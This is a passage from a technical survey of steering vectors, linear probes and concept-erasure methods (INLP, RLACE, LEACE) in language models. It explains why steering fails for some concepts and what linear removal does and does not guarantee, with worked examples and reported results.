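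A probe can also be used to choose when to steer, even if it doesn't supply the steering vector. Herbster and colleagues tested methods that edit a token only if its score is on the wrong side of the probe's threshold. These methods generally preserved the model's other abilities better than adding the vector to every token. The exception was one method when used to steer Llama toward honesty, because activations from unrelated prompts also fell near or below the threshold.

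In their "unknown" experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered with the mean difference, but only on questions that a probe flagged. They compared this with steering every question at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. Abstentions on inconsistent wrong answers rose more with the probe than without it, by 29 points instead of 25 in Llama, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen, and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma. The probe wasn't always the best way to choose questions. In Llama, flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token raised abstentions by 40 points, but lost 29 correct answers out of 845 instead of 21.

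## Why steering fails for some concepts and contexts

Steering can still fail when it uses the mean difference instead of a probe direction. Both vectors have little effect on some concepts, and a vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual prompts. Shafran and Geva (2026) show in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that the effect of a small push along any direction is the product of three factors. All three depend on the text the model is processing, and the push does almost nothing if any of them is close to zero.

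### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva measure how strongly the output expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of the tokens associated with it. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't". Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits, which are the scores the model converts into probabilities, by approximately Jv. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, so it captures how the later layers respond to a small change. The probability pᵢ of token i then changes by

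pᵢ × (change in its logit − average change in logit)

where the average weights each token by its probability. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average.

Let r be a vector with a 1 for each concept token and a 0 for every other token. Summing the changes over the concept tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv under the model's probabilities. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

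change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

The first factor, σ(Jv), is the capacity, which measures how much the push changes the output. If the push raises every logit equally, the capacity is zero and the probabilities stay the same. The second factor, σ(r), is the responsiveness. If the concept tokens have a total probability of m, the responsiveness equals √(m(1−m)), which is largest at m = 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. The correlation is the alignment, which is positive if the push favors the concept tokens over the others.

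Suppose the next word can only be "trust", "doubt" or "money", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the concept is "trust". The responsiveness is then √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The last column gives the change in the probability of "trust" per unit of push, when the push is small.

| Logit changes (trust, doubt, money) | Capacity | Alignment | Change for "trust" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.16 |
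| 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | +0.016 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.46 | 0.33 | +0.06 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the push raises the logit of "trust", but the word becomes less likely because the push raises the logit of "money" more. Responsiveness matters just as much. If "trust" started with a probability of 0.002, the push in the first row would add only about 0.002 instead of 0.16.

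Shafran and Geva illustrate the factors with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They add the mean difference for "green" at one position at a time and calculate the effect on the probability that the next word is "green". Responsiveness is the same in every case because the prediction is always made at the end of the prompt. Capacity is highest at the final position, but alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at that word has 3.2 times the effect of steering at the final position, even though the word is seven positions earlier.

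To see how much each factor matters, the researchers steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with mean-difference vectors for 50 concepts, using 16,000 texts from the web. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. Some of this follows from the formula, since a product shrinks when one of its factors does. The experiment also showed that the formula still works for edits of finite size, and that the factors vary enough between ordinary texts to make the same vector effective in one and useless in another.

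Capacity is concentrated in few directions. In a typical context, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Capacity also determines how much a push changes the output overall. At strength α, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the push, on the same text, is approximately α²/2 times the square of the capacity. Doubling the capacity therefore has the same effect as doubling the strength, on both wanted and unwanted changes. In principle, pushing harder can make up for low capacity, at least while the push is small enough for the approximation to hold.

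Low responsiveness is harder to overcome. As long as steering kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability it added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. That is still 3,200 tokens in a 128,000-token vocabulary, but a vector for a concept that doesn't fit the current sentence has little effect. Random directions also added probability mostly to tokens that were already likely, so the limit comes mainly from the context.

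Any fixed vector is limited because the direction that best promotes a concept varies with context. Shafran and Geva calculated this direction for each concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. A direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. A mean difference should transfer better than these single-context directions because it averages over many contexts.

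### Causal probes

The mean difference had 26% more capacity than the probe directions in these models. Shafran and Geva therefore tried to improve probes by restricting them to directions with high capacity. For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions to which the next few predictions were most sensitive, averaged over the training texts. They trained a linear probe, which they call a causal probe, by projecting its weights back onto the span of these directions after every training step.

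Causal probes raised the median steering score over ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. The score combines how well the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. Each vector was used at its own best strength, so the gain isn't simply the result of stronger steering. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, so they offer little benefit for steering alone. They are more useful when the same vector must also detect the concept. They don't solve the problem of context, because the restriction selects for average capacity and doesn't address responsiveness or alignment in a particular text.

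### Output format and invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) compares two behaviors of Gemma-2-2B that respond very differently to steering. The first is output format. When asked for answers in JSON, a data format that begins with a curly brace, the model always wrapped the JSON in a markdown code block, which begins with three backticks. The researchers subtracted the model's output vector for the backticks from its output vector for the brace. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping from every response, and all the answers were still correct.

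The second behavior is making up facts about things that don't exist. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, the model usually names a city. Yet a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. The difference between the two sets' mean activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more.

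Galeone and colleagues built a second detector from output vectors, subtracting those for confident openings such as "The" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Like the first detector, it separated the two sets almost perfectly. Steering with the first had made fabrication worse, but adding this direction cut it from about 70% to about 40%, without making the model refuse any of the 50 real questions.

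The researchers explain the partial success by comparing this detector with a refusal direction, which they built from words such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine between the two was only 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Steering with the detector rotated 15 degrees toward the refusal direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on questions with more plausible names, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" It caused one false refusal in 55 real questions.

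These results don't show that the rotation was necessary, because Galeone and colleagues didn't test the unrotated directions on the new questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated detector raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%. The evidence that detecting a concept doesn't give control over it is therefore much stronger for the mean difference than for the detector built from words.

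### Why the angle doesn't predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle between the direction that detects a behavior and the direction that controls it predicts whether the behavior can be steered, and concluded that it does not. For format, the cosine between the two directions is 1 only because they used the same vector as both. When they instead built a format detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction. The corresponding detector for invented entities was also nearly perpendicular to its controlling direction.

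A concept also has no single detecting direction. The two perfect detectors of invented entities had a cosine of 0.11 with each other. In several thousand dimensions, many nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same two sets of examples, especially when the sets are small. An angle measured from any one detector therefore depends on how that detector was built.

The angle between the word-based detector and the refusal direction doesn't predict how models behave without steering, either. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, but Gemma-2-2B usually fabricated, Qwen-2.5-1.5B refused about 40% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity.

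In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, by contrast, the cosine between a probe and the mean difference accounted for most of the probe's steering effect, but they already knew that the mean difference steered the behavior. Once a working vector is known for a concept, angles can help compare other candidates, but they don't show whether any working vector exists.

Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the direction that controls a behavior also detects it. The format direction detected its behavior with an AUROC close to 1, but the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. They tested only two behaviors, and the check requires first finding a direction that steers.

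### A failure signal that steering can't correct

The same edit can change the format of every answer, but correcting wrong answers requires a different edit for each question. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a fixed vector could correct wrong answers to medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model had answered the same question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts. These errors look like good candidates for correction because the model can usually answer the question.

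A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors only weakly. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and its AUROC was 0.672. A probe that separated overthinking errors from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, including mean differences, probe weights, edits at several layers and edits along up to five directions at once. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with a vector matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Using the stronger contrast between overthinking errors and correct answers gave +1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and stronger steering gave −3.8. The edits were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of answers in the conditions Liu examined closely, but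 they didn't shift answers toward the correct ones overall.

Liu attributes the steering failure to an overlap between the overthinking signal and the computation the model needs to answer the question. About 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length lay along a direction shared by all three types of error in the study. This shared direction points from wrong answers toward correct ones, yet adding it on every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

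Removing the overthinking direction also lowered accuracy. When Liu projected it out at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas projecting out random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu's abstract attributes this result to LEACE, a formal erasure method, but Liu used the simple mean-difference projection and didn't test LEACE. A variant that adjusts for the spread within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance. Liu acknowledges that the drop in accuracy might mean that overthinking shares a direction with useful computation, or that the direction is part of correct reasoning.

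Liu measured how much of a vector is distinct from the shared error direction, but a high score on this measure can't show that the vector will steer the model. Only 12% of the overthinking vector was distinct, compared with 99.9% of a refusal vector, which did steer. Almost any direction unrelated to medical errors would also score close to 100%, including a random one that steers nothing.

Timing may be a simpler explanation. The main vectors came from the last token of a finished response, after the model had already made its mistake. A probe at the end of the question was only 54.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the signal develops while the model writes its answer. Vectors taken from the end of the question didn't help either, which is expected if there is little signal there.

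More flexible methods did somewhat better. A small nonlinear network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but used ten times as much compute.

The activations were still useful for deciding which answers to trust. Liu trained a separate probe to predict whether an answer was correct. On the test questions, its AUROC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five standard measures of the model's uncertainty. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.635, but required a different prompt that lowered the model's accuracy.

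### Inconsistent effects across examples

Steering can have large effects on individual answers even when its average effect is near zero, because gains and losses cancel out. In Liu's experiment, steering improved some answers and made others worse, and the probe's confidence on a question didn't predict the effect of steering on that question (correlation −0.002).

In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training data that predict such inconsistency. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each question has one answer that matches the target behavior and one that doesn't. The difference between the activations for the two answers gives one vector per question, and the steering vector is the average of these vectors.

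Steering was more reliable when the vectors from individual questions pointed in similar directions. For example, if three questions give (1, 0) and a fourth gives (−1, 0), the average is (0.5, 0), which points the wrong way for the fourth question. Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

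This explanation fits Shafran and Geva's finding that the best direction varies with context. But how well a direction separates examples doesn't reliably predict whether it will steer the model as intended. The mean difference for invented entities separated them perfectly, yet steering with it increased fabrication. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness could steer the model despite poor separation.

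In theory, the vector alone may also not be enough to predict whether steering will promote or suppress a concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats the difference between two activations as a mixture of several overlapping concepts. Different mixtures can produce the same difference vector, and steering with it may promote the target concept in one case and suppress it in another. The paper proves that, in this model, no function of the difference vector and the steering vector can always predict the sign of the effect. The proof doesn't cover methods that use information from the rest of the network, such as Shafran and Geva's, which calculates J for a particular context.

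### Probes too weak to test the claim

Another possibility is that many failed interventions used directions that didn't capture the behavior well enough. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Aamir and Bin Adil asked models factual questions and then objected to the correct answers, for example by asking "Are you certain about that?" A model capitulates if it then switches to a wrong answer.

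For each question on which the model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, the researchers computed the difference between its average activations in the two cases. They averaged these differences over questions to get a single direction. Before collecting data, they had decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70. They then projected the direction out of the activations at every layer and counted how often the model still gave in on held-out questions.

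| Model | AUROC | Capitulation before removal | Change after removal (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In the smallest model, the direction predicted capitulation significantly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, but removing it had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model's behavior. They suggest this helps explain why steering with probes often works poorly.

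Three models are too few to establish such a rule. They differ in size and family as well as in AUROC, and the gap between 0.710 and 0.778 may be partly noise, because each direction came from only 75 to 84 questions. The intervals for the two Qwen models overlap considerably, so the data don't show that removal worked better in the larger one. A fourth direction, with an AUROC of 0.720 in Qwen2.5-14B, would have been a useful test, but the researchers didn't run it.

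Probe quality could be one reason for Liu's null results, since the overthinking probe had an AUROC of only 0.672. A probe that weak is a reason not to draw conclusions from a failed intervention. But the vector that separated invented entities perfectly made fabrication worse, so a strong probe doesn't guarantee a successful intervention.

### Concepts beyond the reach of a fixed vector

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes that mean-difference steering works only where a concept already lines up with the model's output. Billa tests this with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. Billa then measures how often the top-ranked token is the correct answer. To find information that the plain logit lens misses, Billa also trains a small nonlinear network to adjust the activation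 before the output step.

The two measures define three cases. If even the nonlinear network can't recover the answer, Billa expects no steering method to work at that layer. If the network can recover it but the logit lens can't, the information is present in a form that the mean difference can't use, though a nonlinear method might. If the logit lens succeeds, steering with the mean difference should work.

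An ordinary logistic regression probe wouldn't reveal which layers can be steered. In Gemma-2-2B, one was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa had to intervene at a late layer to steer questions about London toward Paris. At layer 22, where the logit lens had begun to succeed, the steered model completed "Big Ben is located in" with a reference to the heart of Paris, but the same method had no effect at layer 13.

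Across 24 concepts and five models, a concept's best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Concepts that scored near zero on both measures inflate this correlation. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two.

Gender is an exception that is hard to explain within this framework. Its logit-lens accuracy was 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the probability had little room to rise because it was already about 0.4. However, responsiveness is close to its maximum at that probability under Shafran and Geva's formula, so low capacity or alignment is a more likely cause.

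Billa does not prove that any concept is beyond the reach of linear edits, although Liu describes some concepts in this framework as provably so. The three cases summarize experiments with one-token answers. Billa tested only the mean difference, so another linear vector might succeed where it fails.

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) tests the limits of adding a vector more directly. It studies a small network, with 25.7 million parameters, trained to predict the effects of interventions from data. On some new problems, the network follows a misleading correlation even though a probe can read the true causal structure from its activations. On average, replacing the activations at the data tokens produced 89% of the change in behavior from blanking out the misleading data.

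Adding a vector at the same place had a much smaller effect. The model's bias toward the correlation fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, while the target set in advance was 0.08. Computing a separate vector for each problem made almost no difference. Xun concludes that linear edits at this location are not enough, but two strengths are too few to show that the effect had leveled off. Some of the gap may also come from averaging, since each vector was an average over all the data tokens, whereas the successful replacement gave each token its own activation.

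### Steering without decodability

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports several cases where steering with function vectors succeeded even though the logit lens did not find the answer. This is evidence against the idea that steering works only where the output step can already decode the answer. A function vector is the mean difference between activations on prompts that contain worked examples of a task and prompts that don't. Adding one can make a model perform a task, such as giving a country's capital or a word's antonym, without examples.

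Nadaf tested 12 tasks on each of six models and counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers it produced were correct. Decoding counted as successful if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the logit lens ranked the correct answer in the top ten for more than 10% of prompts.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

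Nadaf found ten cases where steering produced an answer that the logit lens couldn't read, and three where the logit lens could read the answer but steering couldn't produce it. Nadaf had expected the second kind to be more common. In the clearest example of the first kind, adding a function vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the correct capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found it for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

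The logit lens detects only what the output step can read directly, so information can be present even when the lens fails to detect it. A nonlinear probe that Nadaf trained instead recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five, no decoder Nadaf tried recovered it. Nadaf didn't train linear probes, so some of these answers may still be linearly decodable.

The missing answers are less puzzling if a function vector specifies the task and later layers compute the answer. A single vector for capitals couldn't contain every country's capital. Nadaf's results support this reading, since even vectors that produced over 90% correct answers didn't point toward the output vectors of those answers. The task itself may well be decodable, but Nadaf tried to decode only the answer.

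This may also explain why Nadaf could steer at early layers when Billa couldn't. Billa's vectors push the model toward a specific answer, such as "Paris", which seems to work only near the output. Nadaf's vectors start a computation that the model can already perform, so enough layers must remain to carry it out.

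## What linear removal guarantees about a representation

Whether steering works depends on the layers after the edit, so we can only find out by experiment. Linear removal has the narrower goal of preventing any linear probe from predicting the concept from the edited activation, and we can prove which edits achieve it.

After a successful edit, the activations have linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than a constant guess. The definition in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) covers any convex loss function, such as squared error or the loss that logistic regression minimizes.

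### Deleting one probe's direction

In the two-dimensional movie review example, positive reviews average (1, 0), negative reviews average (−1, 0), and the best probe is w = (1, −0.9). Projecting out w moves the class averages to (0.45, 0.50) and (−0.45, −0.50), so they still differ. They would coincide only if the mean difference D = (2, 0) were parallel to w, but the two directions are 42 degrees apart.

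The edited activations all lie on the line perpendicular to w, so a new probe can only use their position on that line. Along this line, the class averages are 1.34 apart, and the standard deviation within a class is 1.38. The new probe therefore has an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.999 for the original.

The larger the angle between a probe's direction and the mean difference, the more of that difference remains after projecting out the probe. For Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness and sentiment probes, the angle was so large that projection would leave 89% to 97% of the mean difference's length.

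### Repeating the projection

One remedy is to train a new probe on the edited activations, project out its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced this method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out* and tested it on gender in GloVe, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%.

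Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

INLP can remove much more than it needs to. In the two-dimensional example, the second round deletes the only remaining direction, which turns every activation into (0, 0). This also erases the second coordinate, the intensity of the wording, even though its average was the same in both classes.

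### Letting an adversary choose the direction

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat removal as a game between two players. One chooses a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions, trying to make the other's loss as large as possible. The other fits the best linear predictor to what remains.

They solved the game exactly for a predictor fitted by least squares. The best direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the label (the "pattern", in Haufe and colleagues' terms), which for a binary label points along the difference between the class means. INLP's first step instead deletes the regression weights (the "filter").

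For classification, they found no exact solution, so they developed an approximate method called RLACE, which improves the two players in turn. They compared it with INLP on short biographies processed by BERT, an early transformer. After each edit, they retrained a linear classifier to predict the person's profession.

| Edit | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
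| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Deleting one probe's direction had almost no effect on how well a new probe could predict gender, but deleting one well-chosen direction reduced the new probe's accuracy to chance. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that removing gender requires deleting many directions, which INLP had to do because it kept deleting the wrong ones.

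Projecting out the mean difference also works, without any game. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) did this to word vectors. The single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbors less.

### The exact condition

Belrose and colleagues proved that activations are linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same average activation, or equivalently, each coordinate has zero covariance with the label.

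If the average activation is the same for every class, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under any convex loss. By convexity, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is its prediction for the average activation, which is the same for every class. A constant predictor that always gives this output therefore does at least as well.

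Equal class averages are also necessary to prevent a linear probe from doing better than a constant guess. If two classes have different averages, a logistic regression that starts from the best constant guess can lower its loss by moving its weights a small step along the difference between those averages.

The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it doesn't extend to accuracy or AUROC. Suppose every negative review has a score of 0, while a positive review has a score of −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both classes average 0, so the score is linearly guarded, and logistic regression would give it a weight of zero. But if the classes are equally large, a classifier that labels scores below −0.5 positive and all others negative is correct 95% of the time.

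### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

For a linear edit of a binary concept, the condition is that the edit maps the difference between the two class means to zero. Many edits do this, and Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and edited activations. They call it LEACE (least-squares concept erasure).

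LEACE first rescales and rotates the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated, which is called whitening. It then projects out the directions that covary with the label and reverses the whitening. In symbols,

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation, W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix, Σ is the total covariance, and P projects onto the whitened covariance between activations and label. (If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.) The same formula minimizes the change under every inner product, so it doesn't matter which coordinates of the activation one considers most important.

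For a binary concept, the covariance with the label is a multiple of D. Substituting this into the formula gives

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·D)] D

with w = Σ⁻¹D, which has the same direction as the discriminant. LEACE therefore uses the best probe to measure how much of the concept is present but subtracts that amount along the mean difference.

In the example, μ = 0 and w·D = 2, so the activation (h₁, h₂) becomes (0.9h₂, h₂). The table compares this with the other edits.

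| Edit | Activation afterwards | AUROC of a new probe | Average squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project out w | on the line perpendicular to w | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Project out D | (0, h₂) | 0.5 | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.9h₂, h₂) | 0.5 | 1.19 |

Projecting out D sets the first coordinate to 0 even for very intense reviews, which normally have an unusual value there. LEACE instead sets it to the midpoint between the averages for positive and negative reviews of the same intensity, so the edited activation still looks fairly ordinary.

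The difference in how many dimensions are deleted is larger for concepts with many classes. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

### When ordinary steering-style removal is LEACE

People who steer models usually remove a concept by projecting out the normalized mean difference. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is exactly LEACE if the activations are already whitened, with mean zero and identity covariance. Under those assumptions, the discriminant and the mean difference also point the same way, so projecting out the probe has the same effect as projecting out the mean difference.

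Real activations are far from whitened. In Emneby and colleagues' Llama experiment, for example, their variances were very unequal. Projecting out the mean difference still achieves linear guardedness, since that only requires equal class averages, but it changes the activations more than necessary. Projecting out the probe direction generally doesn't achieve linear guardedness, and it also changes the activations more than guardedness requires.

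Gaintseva and colleagues also show that doubling the amount LEACE subtracts reverses the concept's covariance with the activations instead of removing it. In the example, the average positive review then moves to (−1, 0), the center of the negative class, and the variances and covariance within each class stay the same.

### Nonlinear predictors

Linear guardedness makes the class averages equal, but the classes may still differ in other ways. Suppose the second coordinate has an average of 0 in both positive and negative reviews, but a standard deviation of 3 in positive reviews and 1 in negative ones. Every successful edit in the table except INLP preserves this coordinate. A classifier that calls a review positive when the coordinate is more than about 1.6 from zero would be correct 74% of the time.

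Nonlinear classifiers can still recover a concept from real representations after linear removal. In Ravfogel and colleagues' GloVe experiment, a linear classifier could only guess gender after 35 rounds of INLP, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. After RLACE, nonlinear classifiers were more than 90% accurate. The INLP and RLACE papers therefore recommend passing the edited vectors only to a linear classifier. The later layers of a language model aren't linear, so the guarantee doesn't prevent them from recovering the concept.

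One response is to use nonlinear probes for the edit. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the concept, then uses the network's gradient at each activation to move that activation toward the decision boundary. It repeats this with a new network each time. With a linear probe, a step of the right size is the same as an INLP step, but with a nonlinear probe the direction varies between activations, so the edit doesn't reduce the number of dimensions.

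It is hard to know when such a process has finished, because a different classifier may succeed where the trained ones fail. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this when they used adversarial training to make BERT predict professions while preventing another network from predicting gender. By the end, that network's accuracy was close to chance, but newly trained classifiers recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

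Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Other data and other layers

The class averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. On a new sample from the same source, small differences remain because the eraser was fitted to estimated averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using face images with labels such as "smiling". After LEACE, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, but 0.54 to 0.55 on new people, depending on the image model. A nonlinear probe scored 0.86 to 0.90. The squared size of the leftover difference, in whitened coordinates, grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting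 examples.

A change in the kind of data can cause a much larger failure. Suppose 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones are about comedies, and that sentiment shifts the activation by a vector s and comedy by a vector g. The mean difference is then s + 0.8g, and LEACE maps this sum to zero. On new reviews in which genre and sentiment are independent, the mean difference is s. Unless s and g are parallel, the edit doesn't map s to zero, so sentiment is linearly decodable again. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions suggest a similar risk for prompts. They depended heavily on the framing, so removing one may leave much of another.

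The guarantee also applies only to the edited activation. Later layers can make the concept linearly decodable again by combining the remaining information nonlinearly, or they can copy the concept from unedited token positions. In the Othello network, later layers partly restored the original board after an edit.

Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies a LEACE eraser at every layer. It fits the erasers in order, each to the activations produced with the earlier erasers applied. Fitting them all on the unedited model can fail, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next.

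### Leakage within groups

A concept can be linearly guarded in a dataset as a whole but not within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that removing gender from a collection of biographies might still leave it detectable within the subset about nurses. He and colleagues proved that this is sometimes unavoidable.

In the main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays (vectors computed by an image model) so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax is present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

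Suppose that, among images with the same diagnosis, the average embedding is the same with and without a tube. Call this average m₁ for pneumothorax and m₀ for no pneumothorax. The averages for all images with and without a tube are then

0.88m₁ + 0.12m₀ and 0.11m₁ + 0.89m₀

which differ by 0.77(m₁ − m₀). Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ = m₀. But then the diagnosis is linearly guarded too, and the embeddings are useless for linear detection of pneumothorax. Whenever the task and the concept are correlated, an eraser can't protect the concept both overall and within task groups while also preserving a linear signal for the task.

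He and colleagues use the term "conditional leakage" for information about the concept that an embedding contains beyond what the task label provides. To reduce it, they adapted LEACE to equalize the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall. With their version, TC-LEACE, anyone can still infer from the diagnosis that a patient probably has a tube. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for an image model trained on chest X-rays. For the first two rows, the researchers used validation data to choose between a linear and a nonlinear classifier.

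| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the LEACE embeddings predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, so they contain information about it beyond the diagnosis. A hospital that tested them only on all images together might miss this, because their AUROC there is 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

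Most of this leakage is nonlinear, so the conflict He and colleagues proved explains only a small part of it. When they fitted LEACE to the same embeddings they released, which eliminates sampling error, a linear classifier still had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups. TC-LEACE reduced these to 0.502 and 0.483. Its larger benefit is that it avoids most of LEACE's damage to linear detection of pneumothorax.

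That benefit depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the face images, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The hospital result comes from a single pair of labels, and only about 100 of the examples used for fitting showed a tube without pneumothorax.

### Preserving information about a task

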